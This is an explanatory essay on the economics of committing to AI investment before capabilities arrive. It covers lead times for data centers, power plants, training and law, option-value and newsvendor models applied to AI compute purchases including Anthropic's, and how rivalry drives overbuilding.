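# Committing to AI before it arrives: forecasts, early investment and stranded commitments

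## Why commitments are made before the capability exists

Companies, utilities, governments and schools often make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that they cannot easily reverse, years before they know what AI will be able to do. A cloud computing company orders chips for a data center that has not been built, and the local utility plans a power station to supply it. A hospital decides how many radiologists to train, and a parliament drafts rules for AI systems that do not exist yet. All of them act on forecasts. A *capability forecast* predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. A *demand forecast* predicts how much AI service, computing or electricity customers will buy. Demand depends on capability, but people may choose not to buy AI that works. Either forecast can be too high or too low, and both errors do damage, often to people who had no part in the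 decision.

A ferry company can illustrate four more terms. The company expects more passengers and orders a new ship. The order is a *commitment*, meaning a contract, building, staffing decision or rule that is hard or expensive to undo. The three years the shipyard needs to deliver the ship are the *lead time*, the interval between committing to something and being able to use it. The company's deposit, which it cannot get back, is a *sunk cost*. Then the government opens a bridge, and the passengers drive across. The company still owes the bank fifteen years of payments on the ship. Those payments are a *stranded commitment*, one that people must still pay for, or obey if it is a rule, after the forecast behind it has failed.

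Confusing a sunk cost, which is money already spent, with a stranded commitment, which is money still to be paid, leads to bad decisions. Suppose a developer has spent $6 billion on a $10 billion project when demand disappoints, and the finished building will be worth only $5 billion. Stopping now loses $6 billion. Finishing costs another $4 billion but reduces the total loss to $5 billion, so the developer should finish. This is one reason new capacity can keep arriving long after everyone in the industry knows the forecast was too high.

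### Lead times and the pace of AI

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized computers that train and run AI models. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, estimated that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI is to use, would take about two years to build and cost $32 billion, including equipment. The large sites that Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in only 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. These figures leave out part of the wait, because Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing becomes visible or local permits show that work has begun. By then the developer has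 already had to find land, money and a source of power.

Klaus and MacCarthy (2025) wrote in *Boom or bust*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that large power plants and transmission lines take eight to ten years to plan, permit and build, while data center developers ask utilities for power within two to three. To meet such a request on time, a utility would have had to start the project at least five years before the customer asked. Few utilities could have predicted this demand. The industry plans over decades, as the trade publication Utility Dive pointed out, whereas most of the AI surge dates from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

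Training people and passing laws also take years. After a first degree, a radiologist in the United States spends four years in medical school and typically five more in hospital training. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties taking effect later.

The most cited measure of the speed of AI progress is the *time horizon*, estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving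 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Commitment | Lead time | Doublings of the time horizon in that time, at one every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data center, construction to operation | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt) | About 4 to 12 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | About 11 |
| US radiologist, after a first degree | 9 years | About 30 |
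| Large power plant or transmission line | 8 to 10 years (Klaus and MacCarthy) | About 27 to 33 |

The last column is useful for comparison but is a poor prediction. Thirty doublings would make the tasks about a billion times longer, which is not a meaningful length, so the trend must slow or the measure must stop working well before a power station ordered today starts up. The extrapolation is fragile even over two years. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which implies that the horizon grows roughly 48-fold while a two-year data center is built. With ten more months of evidence, the estimated doubling time fell to 3.6 months, which implies roughly 100-fold growth.

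Firms commit early mainly because one that waits until the capability exists must then go another lead time without the building, while a rival that guessed earlier serves the customers. The scarce inputs may also be gone. Daniel Farris, a lawyer who works on data center and energy contracts, told Utility Dive that data center operators had already secured much of the power that plants can supply on request. These operators include the *hyperscalers*, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Waiting does let a firm learn more before making an irreversible choice, a benefit economists call the *option value of waiting*, but the firm then gets its building later.

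### From forecast to payoff

A commitment can fail even if the capability forecast is right, because a return on a particular building depends on more than a better AI model. The model must be capable of the work, people must adopt it, and they must pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. The computing they pay for must also run in that building, on power from a particular plant, although it could run in someone else's facilities. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

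The gains can be large when every step in the chain succeeds. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, estimates that services sold from new AI data centers could soon add to US output by an amount comparable to the investment itself. The estimate assumes that data centers stay as busy, and prices as high, as they were when it was made. The paper also lists short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand as medium-term risks.

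A benchmark trend can continue on schedule while AI falls short in ordinary work, and the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The comparison does not refute METR, which sets well-defined tasks under controlled conditions, whereas work inside a company is messy and hard to score. But for somebody about to sign a fifteen-year lease, AI's performance in ordinary work matters more than its performance on the benchmark, and a gap that wide is enough to ruin a plan based on the benchmark.

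Adoption can fail even if the capability arrives. Software might read scans as well as a radiologist does while the law, insurers or patients still require a doctor's signature. A hospital that had cut its training places would then have too few doctors to sign.

Heavy use of AI does not guarantee healthy income. Advait Arun, who studies energy finance at the nonprofit Center for Public Enterprise, told Utility Dive that the companies competing to run AI models for customers offer "fairly identical services". When rivals sell near-substitutes, price competition can pass most of the benefit to customers, and the company that owes money on the building may see little of it. For a hospital or a school, which sells no AI, the equivalent of revenue is the staff time saved.

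An AI data center can lose its tenant even if AI improves exactly as forecast and revenue grows. Epoch estimates that processors in an AI data center can draw over 100 kilowatts in a single cabinet, against about 10 in an ordinary data center, and they need liquid cooling to match. This makes the building awkward for other uses. If a new generation of chips does four times the work per unit of electricity, but in cabinets too dense for the old building to cool, the tenant may move to a newer site and leave the old building empty. Whether that happens depends on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. One building with the new chips can serve the customers of four equally large old ones, so usage has to quadruple to keep the same amount of space busy. AI usage might well grow that much, but a lender to the old building depends on that growth even if the loan documents don't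 mention chips.

A site can also lose its customer for reasons specific to that site. Epoch AI reported in *OpenAI Stargate* that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene while its other Stargate sites went ahead. Epoch still thought there was time to finish the full $500 billion program by 2029.

A forecaster who gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones have held, should give the whole chain only 41%. Real outcomes are less binary, and a surplus at one link can make up for a shortfall at another, as when many new users offset a fall in price. Even so, a well-founded belief that AI will keep improving is a much weaker reason to build a given data center than it seems.

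### What each error costs

A forecast that proves too high leaves idle plants and the debt that paid for them. Short contracts make this worse. Klaus and MacCarthy note that utilities are building gas plants that typically run for 30 years to supply data centers whose contracts last 10 or 15. Even if the customer makes every payment and then leaves, half or more of the plant's life remains, and somebody has to cover what the utility still owes on it. That may be the utility's shareholders or its *ratepayers*, the households and businesses whose bills repay its investments. A replacement customer may be hard to find. Arun pointed out that an abandoned project could leave hundreds of megawatts of grid connection unused, with no other customer large enough to take it up.

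A forecast that proves too low leads to a shortage. Prices rise, and customers who cannot get service either go to a competitor that built more or go without. These losses are harder to see than those from building too much, because a firm records an empty data center as a write-down but does not record the sales it missed for lack of capacity. A hospital that trained too few radiologists sees the effect years later, as a waiting list.

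The errors also differ in how long they last. A shortage lasts roughly one lead time, the time it takes to build the missing capacity. A surplus can last as long as the obligation does, unless demand catches up or somebody else takes the asset on. For a data center on a long lease, that means perhaps two years of shortage against a decade or more of rent. For a power plant the two are proportionally closer, with eight to ten years of shortage against a 30-year life. A shortage is therefore much more serious for a grid than for a cloud company, which can build again fairly quickly if power is available.

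### The present scale

Companies are now investing very large sums on the basis of these forecasts. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending (money for buildings, chips and other equipment) by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and as of June 2026 the forecast for 2026 was about $755 billion. That is roughly 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, although some of the AI money goes abroad. Wachter and Wachter conclude that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion. By the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from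 the stock market*. Excluding Oracle and SpaceX, which each appear on only one list, the total rose from $690 billion to as much as $740 billion, partly because the later figure uses the top of one company's range instead of the middle. TrendForce, a research firm that tracks nine American and Chinese companies, expects spending of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Annual spending also excludes more than $3 trillion that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to pay later, much of it off their balance sheets and some of it for leases that run for 30 years, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.

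### The evidence

The evidence on when such commitments do harm starts with economic models, which show when to build now, when to wait, and why rivals may together build more than any of them would choose alone. The scored record of past forecasts of AI and its electricity use follows, because the models require an estimate of how wrong forecasts tend to be. Railways, fibre networks and power stations then provide cases whose outcomes are already known. Evidence from the current boom comes next, starting with company accounts and central bank data on who is exposed, then chip prices, then the utility cases and local tax deals that decide who pays. Employment data and the history of earlier rules come last and cover commitments in staffing and law.

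## What economic models say about building now or waiting

Business students learn to add up a project's expected income, convert it to today's money, and go ahead if the total exceeds the cost. This rule works when the choice is between now and never, but it can give the wrong answer when the builder could also decide next year, because starting today gives up the option value of waiting. Economists have spent fifty years working out how large that value is.

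### What a year's delay is worth

A hypothetical plant costs 100 to build. High and low demand are equally likely, and the plant is worth 180 if demand is high and 40 if it is low. Its average value is 110, so building now gains 10 on average.

Suppose the builder can wait a year, by which time everyone knows whether demand is high or low. If demand is low, the builder doesn't build and loses nothing. If it is high, the builder builds but has missed the first year's income, which reduces the 180 to 160. At a discount rate of 10%, paying 100 next year is equivalent to paying 90.9 today. The builder therefore gains 69.1 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of about 34.5.

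Waiting is better by 24.5, mainly because it avoids a loss of 60 when demand is low. That happens half the time, so avoiding it is worth 30 on average. Paying later saves another 4.5, while missed income costs 10 on average. If the plant were worth 300 instead of 180 when demand is high, waiting would still be better by 24.5, provided the delay still cost 20. A larger payoff is therefore not in itself a reason to build now. The choice depends on how much of that payoff a delay would lose, and in this example waiting stops being better once the delay loses more than about 69 when demand is high.

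The decision also depends on the chance of high demand. Building now makes a profit on average if that chance is above 43%, but waiting is still the better choice unless it is above about 85%.

The calculation follows the method in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, by the economist Robert Pindyck (1990). In Pindyck's example, a widget factory costs $800. An owner who builds at once gains $300 on average, while one who waits a year to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls gains $386 on average. Selling widgets forward at a fixed price removes the risk of building early, but waiting is still better because an owner who builds gives up the option of not building. According to Pindyck, the ordinary rule holds when there is little or no time to wait, for example because a patent is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

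### How far benefits should exceed costs

The idea came from conservation. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land. Development cannot be reversed, but land left alone for another year can still be developed later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the usual comparison of costs and benefits overstates the case for development, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

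McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, used a canal through the Everglades as their illustration and then calculated the margin by which benefits ought to exceed costs. In the simplest version of their model the cost F is fixed, while the value of the finished project, V, drifts and fluctuates at random, much as a share price does. The firm should build when V/F first reaches

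ε / (ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ.

σ is the size of the yearly swings in V, α is V's average growth rate and ρ is the interest rate. The table applies the formula with ρ at 2%.

| Yearly swings in value | Average growth in value | Yearly chance that the value drops to zero | Build when value reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0 | 0 | 2.0 times cost |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.6 times cost |
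| 14% | −5% | 0 | 1.2 times cost |
| 14% | 0 | 10% | 1.3 times cost |

The first row gives the paper's best-known result, that with reasonable numbers it can be worth waiting until a project's benefits are twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986) kept this result in the published version. With the same numbers, the right to build later is worth 25 cents per dollar of the project's cost, even if the project would only break even today. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach into a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, in 1994.

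AI data centers have features of all four rows. Their expected income swings widely, which favors waiting. But rivals are building too, so a developer that waits may lose customers to them. The theory does not determine which effect is larger in general. To justify building now, a developer has to defend a claim about how fast the opportunity is shrinking, because a claim about how large AI will become is not enough.

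Waiting has no value if the builder can always get the money back, but few projects are that reversible. Pindyck pointed out that even new office computers resell for well below what they cost, and that hiring and training workers is partly irreversible because firing them is expensive. McDonald and Siegel applied the same analysis to scrapping a project. If a hospital expects software to read its scans, closing its radiology training program may be hard to undo, and continuing to train is the equivalent of waiting. In that case, an expected saving is not enough reason to close the program.

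### How much to order

A company buying computing capacity usually has to decide how much to buy, which is harder than deciding whether to build or wait. The standard tool is the *newsvendor rule*. A newsvendor buys papers each morning for 60 cents, sells them for $1 and throws away the leftovers. Running one paper short costs 40 cents in lost profit, called the cost of underage (Cu). Each leftover paper costs 60 cents, called the cost of overage (Co).

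Ordering another paper is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it, times the 40-cent profit, exceeds the chance of being stuck with it, times the 60-cent loss. The vendor should therefore stop at the quantity where the chance of demand falling short of the order is Cu/(Cu + Co), here 40/(40 + 60), or 40%. A vendor who does this sells out on 60% of days. When the margin is thin, the best order sells out often, even if the forecast is good.

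Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a problem of this kind at a conference on December 3, 2025. Anthropic had to decide then how much computing to buy for 2027, because data centers take one to two years to build, but Amodei did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion. He called this the "cone of uncertainty", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Buying too little would send customers to competitors, and buying too much could bankrupt the company. He said the buffer in the cone "is basically determined by my margins", which is close to what the newsvendor rule implies.

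The rule requires a profit margin, and the one used here is invented. Suppose each dollar of revenue requires 60 cents of capacity, a 40% margin, and revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 billion and $50 billion. If idle capacity is worth nothing, Anthropic should order enough for $32 billion of revenue, which is 40% of the way up the range and below the $35 billion midpoint. If the company can recover half the cost of idle capacity, Co falls to 30 cents, the ratio rises to 57%, and the order rises to about $37 billion.

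| Invented margin | Order if idle capacity is worth nothing | Order if half its cost can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $26 billion | $30 billion |
| 40% | $32 billion | $37 billion |
| 60% | $38 billion | $42.5 billion |

The right margin is debatable even with Anthropic's accounts, because it depends on whether research is counted as a cost. Computing and infrastructure, including for research, took 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*, Yicai), which leaves a margin of 42%, close to the invented figure. Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.28 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). On that basis the margin is about 85% and the order would be about $46 billion, a difference of $13 billion from the order at 42%.

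The difference arises because an AI company can use capacity that it cannot sell. Amodei illustrated this with round numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and uses the other half to train new models. If demand is lower than expected, the company shifts computing to research and its profit disappears. If demand is higher, it shifts computing to customers and earns more. He concluded that a profit is a sign that the company underestimated demand. The research value of unsold capacity offsets part of its cost, which justifies a larger order, but it doesn't provide cash to pay the next month's bill.

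### Bankruptcy

The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit over many days, which assumes the seller can come back after a bad one. A company that cannot pay its suppliers may not get another try. Amodei described this risk to Patel. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so the company could in principle order computing worth $1 trillion a year. Amodei said that if revenue then came to $800 billion, no hedge on earth could prevent bankruptcy. The same would happen if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if it came a year later than forecast.

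The $800 billion case is weak because it assumes that a company spends its entire forecast revenue on computing, which leaves no margin to absorb a shortfall. With a 40% margin, a company expecting $1 trillion would order $600 billion of computing, and revenue of $800 billion would cover it. In the other two cases, revenue would still fall far short of $600 billion. Fivefold growth would bring it to only $250 billion, and a forecast that was a year early would leave it at $100 billion. *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) reports a related point from Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, that tiny differences in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes. For example, tenfold growth a year is about 21% a month, and fivefold growth is about 14%.

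Amodei's safeguard was to buy only as much computing as Anthropic could pay for even in a "10th percentile" scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. The 10th percentile of the $20 billion to $50 billion revenue range is $23 billion. If computing were Anthropic's only expense, $23 billion would buy enough capacity to serve $38 billion of revenue, which exceeds the $32 billion target from the newsvendor rule. The safeguard would then not reduce the purchase, because capacity costs so much less than the revenue it can serve.

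If the company also has $8 billion of salaries and other fixed bills (another invented figure) and no savings or credit, it has only $15 billion left for computing, enough to serve $25 billion of revenue. To avoid bankruptcy, it orders computing for $25 billion of revenue instead of $32 billion, which lowers its average profit by about $0.8 billion. A richer company with the same forecast and margin could order enough for the full $32 billion.

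Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's prediction that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within a few years, probably one or two. Anyone who believed that, Patel argued, should buy as much computing as possible. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow, which might take one year, two or even five. The newsvendor rule supports his distinction between capability and demand, because the right order depends on demand in the year the bill is due. Patel still suspected that the caution fitted someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. A small order can't confirm this, since thin margins, fear of bankruptcy and a pessimistic forecast can all lead to one. Patel also objected that a competitor might buy a trillion dollars of computing anyway, and the next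 section discusses that rivalry.

### How the range turned out

Amodei's range could have meant total sales during 2026 or *annualized revenue* (a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year) at the end of 2026. In December 2025 he said that revenue would be between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of that year, and that he did not know whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion "a year from now", according to *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors*.

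The $8 billion to $10 billion was almost certainly annualized revenue, since it cannot have been total sales for 2025. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reports that Anthropic was projecting that sales would quadruple in 2026 to as much as $18 billion, which implies about $4.5 billion in 2025. Annualized revenue had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and Amodei used the word "annualized" when he gave Patel the $10 billion figure.

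Amodei's range proved too low. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or $68 billion annualized, well above the top of the range with three months still to go. Even if Amodei meant total sales for the year, revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months, and a fourth quarter equal to the third would bring the total to about $50 billion, the top of the range.

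An order sized for $32 billion would have run out in the spring, since second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion was already $46 billion annualized. Anthropic's actual orders are not known in enough detail to compare with the worked example, but the company did end up short and bought computing on short-term contracts. The company wrote in its filing that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals. It blamed these purchases for most of a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. But the quarter also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation program, without which there would have been no operating loss. The adjusted operating margin, which leaves out those charges and stock-based pay, is a better measure of the damage. It fell from 19% to 15%.

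That is a mild penalty for such a large error, and it changes the rule. If a company can buy extra capacity at the last minute, ordering too little costs it only the premium on that capacity. Suppose last-minute capacity costs 80 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 60. Then Cu is 20 cents, the ratio falls from 40% to 25%, and the best early order drops from $32 billion to $27.5 billion. Ordering low and topping up later may have been a good strategy for Anthropic, but it worked because somebody else had built the spare capacity in advance and taken the risk that it would stand idle. If every AI company ordered low, there would be much less spare capacity to buy, and it would cost more.

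### Building in stages and paying for flexibility

A builder can often commit in stages, but splitting a project into equal parts does not help by itself. If the owner of the plant that costs 100 builds half now and waits on the other half, the average gain is about 22, midway between the gains from building it all now and from waiting on all of it. Stages help when a cheap first step protects the builder from most of the losses from delay.

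Suppose a year's delay would lose 80 of the plant's 180, perhaps because the queue for a grid connection is long. Building now is then better, with a gain of 10 compared with about 4.5 from waiting. But suppose the builder can also spend 15 of the 100 today on land, permits and the grid connection, which reduces the loss from a year's delay to 20. The builder pays the remaining 85 next year if demand is high and abandons the site if it is low. The average gain is about 26, more than under either other plan. If demand is low, the builder loses 15, compared with 60 for the finished plant.

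Contracts can be flexible in a similar way. Under a *take-or-pay contract* the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if some of it goes unused, so unused capacity is like the newsvendor's worthless leftovers. With the invented 40% margin and the $20 billion to $50 billion range, the best order under such a contract earns $10.4 billion on average before fixed bills. If the buyer can return idle capacity for a refund of half its cost, that average rises to $11.4 billion. The buyer should therefore pay up to about $1 billion for the right to return capacity, and a supplier who believes the same forecast should charge at least what the returned capacity is likely to cost it.

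Anthropic's commitments contain some flexibility. 吕 reported that about $213.8 billion of roughly $895 billion came with termination rights or with conditions for taking effect, such as the partner obtaining finance, the facility being ready or regulators giving approval. Such conditions can also hurt the buyer, and Anthropic warned that some capacity might arrive late, shrink or cost more if its partners could not borrow. Kahn reported that Anthropic was also moving business customers from pay-as-you-go to non-cancelable contracts lasting several years, with minimum spending in return for lower prices. These contracts make demand more predictable for Anthropic, while customers take on the risk that they will need less AI than they have paid for.

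### Missing probabilities and other people's losses

These calculations give precise orders, but any error in the assumed probabilities carries over to the order, and nobody has reliable probabilities for AI demand. Amodei gave two endpoints but did not say how likely the figures in between were. If revenue grows by multiplication, it is arguably more natural to treat equal percentage steps as equally likely than equal dollar steps, and that change alone lowers the order from $32 billion to about $29 billion. Extending the range to $100 billion, to allow for another year of tenfold growth, raises the order to $52 billion.

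A decision can sometimes be right even if the probabilities are inaccurate. The owner of the plant that costs 100 should wait whether the chance of high demand is 45% or 80%. The assumption that a year's delay will reveal demand is more doubtful. A developer would learn a good deal about capability from a year of better benchmark scores, but perhaps little about what customers will pay. A developer with a long lead time also has to forecast further ahead after waiting, because the plant will open later.

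The models also assume that the decision-maker bears the whole loss. In McDonald and Siegel's canal example, the cost includes the lost enjoyment of the park, which a private company digging the canal might have left out. The owners of an AI company can likewise ignore part of a loss if they can walk away from its debts.

The table shows how much difference this makes in the example with $8 billion of fixed bills. It gives average results in billions of dollars for three orders, assuming that creditors (suppliers and lenders) absorb whatever the company cannot pay.

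| Order, in revenue served | Chance the company cannot pay its bills | Average gain to owners | Average loss to creditors | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 10% | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| $32 billion | 24% | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| $39 billion | 38% | 3.75 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The $32 billion order gives owners and creditors the highest combined gain. Owners who can leave unpaid bills to others gain most on average from an order of about $39 billion, although the combined gain is then a third lower and the company fails more than one time in three. They would choose the larger order even with an accurate forecast and correct arithmetic. Creditors who understood this would charge more or demand security, which would make the larger order less attractive to owners. A utility's ratepayers can't negotiate such terms and depend on regulators to do it for them.

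## What models of rivalry say about building too much

Competition weakens the case for waiting. For the plant that costs 100, waiting a year is the better choice only if the delay would lose the firm less than about 69 when demand is high, and a rival that opens first could easily take that much. Each firm then has a reason to build early, and together they may build more than customers will pay for.

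### A race between two firms

Two cloud companies compete for customers who will spend 100 in total on computing. Each company can build small, at a cost of 20, or large, at a cost of 40. If they build the same size, they split the revenue equally. If only one builds large, it wins 80 of the 100, because customers prefer a supplier that doesn't run out.

| | Firm B builds small | Firm B builds large |
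|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds small** | A earns 30, B earns 30 | A earns 0, B earns 40 |
| **Firm A builds large** | A earns 40, B earns 0 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to build large or small. If B builds small, A earns 40 by building large and 30 by building small. If B builds large, A earns 10 by building large and nothing by building small. The same payoffs apply to B, so each firm earns more by building large, whatever the other does. Both therefore build large and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 30 each by building small. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that large AI firms are in this position, because heavy investment is the best choice for each of them. An agreement to build less would help the firms, but competition law generally forbids rivals from making one.

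The race also leaves the firms more exposed to low revenue. Suppose total revenue is equally likely to be 100 or 60. If both firms build small, each makes a profit of 30 or 10. If both build large, each makes a profit of 10 or a loss of 10. Building large is still each firm's best choice on average, so both accept a 50% chance of a loss that neither would face if both built small.

Rivalry can also lead firms to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release AI that might prove unsafe. Companies may release it too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, in which case too few enter. A developer could likewise wait to see whether a competitor's data center fills up before building its own.

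### How far firms overbuild

The most direct estimate for AI comes from *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Rungcharoenkitkul assumes that firms are competing for a few dominant positions, so each spends partly to take business from the others and ignores their losses. Firms also borrow, and they finance one another through circular stakes, in which a chip maker or cloud company buys shares in an AI developer that promises to buy its chips or computing power. The equipment has few other uses, so firms that get into trouble must sell it at very low prices.

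After fitting the model to company accounts and disclosed deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and borrowing to commit early makes a bust more likely.

BIS economists used the same model in their *Annual Economic Report 2026* to calculate the AI sector's surplus after paying for investment and debt, assuming total investment of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The surplus shrinks as investment rises, and it can turn negative if AI proves half as productive as expected and some of the financing falls through. The BIS adds that shortages of chips and power can make overbuilding worse, because firms respond by signing long contracts to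 secure future capacity.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market. If AI companies keep selling close substitutes, a firm that outspends its rivals may gain little lasting advantage, and so has less reason to race. But firms would still race if their managers believed that a few firms would take most of the market.

Making firms bear more of the losses could give them a reason to wait again. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. Tan argues that the race can stop only if developers bear the losses from a disaster themselves, and calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Common rules can also help. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago described a model in which firms may support regulation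 because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both models concern safety, but liability would work similarly for ordinary financial losses, because a developer that would have to pay for a power station built on its behalf has more reason to wait.

### What spending implies about productivity

If firms race, their spending is a poor guide to what AI will be worth, though investors and governments often treat it as evidence. Wachter and Wachter used this kind of evidence to estimate how productive AI must be for the big five companies' plans to make sense.

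The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Equipment in the model loses a quarter of its value each year, so if that spending only replaced what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. Their actual and planned spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which would replace what wears out and raise the stock to about $1,669 billion, or 2.7 times its earlier level.

Each extra dollar of equipment earns less than the one before, and Wachter and Wachter assume that firms buy until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the stock of equipment firms want rises in proportion to productivity, so firms that want 2.7 times as much must believe that the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive. If the true increase is smaller, the last investments lose money.

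The figure is sensitive to the estimate of spending in 2027. No company has published official guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated the spending at $1,090 billion, or 44% of the total. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the implied productivity increase would be about 2.4 times.

### Building ahead of the next breakthrough

Firms may also be building for advances that have not happened yet. Wachter and Wachter represent this possibility with a boom term:

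Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p·e^((1−α)ξ)

Here p is the chance that AI productivity jumps again next year, and ξ is the log size of that jump. It is assumed to equal the first jump, so productivity would again rise by a factor of e^ξ, or 2.7. Equipment owners' share of output, α, is set at one third. If the jump comes, equipment already in place earns about 1.93 times as much that year as it would without one. Ω is the probability-weighted average of this multiple, which is 1 if there is no jump. Ω therefore equals 1 if p is zero and about 1.47 if p is 50%.

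Equipment has to be in place before the jump to earn the extra income, so a chance of a jump justifies buying some of it early. A 50% chance raises the best stock of equipment by 78%, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, before anyone knows whether the jump will happen.

This appears to contradict the option value of waiting, since uncertainty is now a reason to build. The results differ because, in the model, firms can recover the full value of equipment that hasn't worn out. In its simplest version, if no further jump comes, the best stock of equipment falls back to $1,763 billion within a year. Normal wear would remove only part of the surplus, so firms would have to sell about $460 billion of equipment at full value while every other AI firm was also trying to sell. If they can't, building ahead of the jump is riskier than the formula implies, and waiting is worth more.

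Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the probabilities below follow from that choice and are not estimates from data.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of output | Added GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| One | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Two | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% |

The abstract gives a range of 5 to 58 percentage points of added growth by 2030, which matches these figures, but the introduction puts the top case at about 40 points. Timing probably explains the difference. The 58-point figure is for firms that have finished expanding, but elsewhere the paper assumes that they close only a third of the gap each year. With that assumption, the paper's equations give roughly 40 points in 2030 and the rest later.

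Even the lowest case is far above estimates that add up AI's effects task by task. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Either such estimates leave out something the companies can see, or the companies are spending too much.

### When spending is weak evidence

In the two-firm example, rivalry leads each firm to spend 40 instead of 20, although customers spend 100 in either case. An economist who inferred productivity from the firms' spending would wrongly conclude that productivity had doubled.

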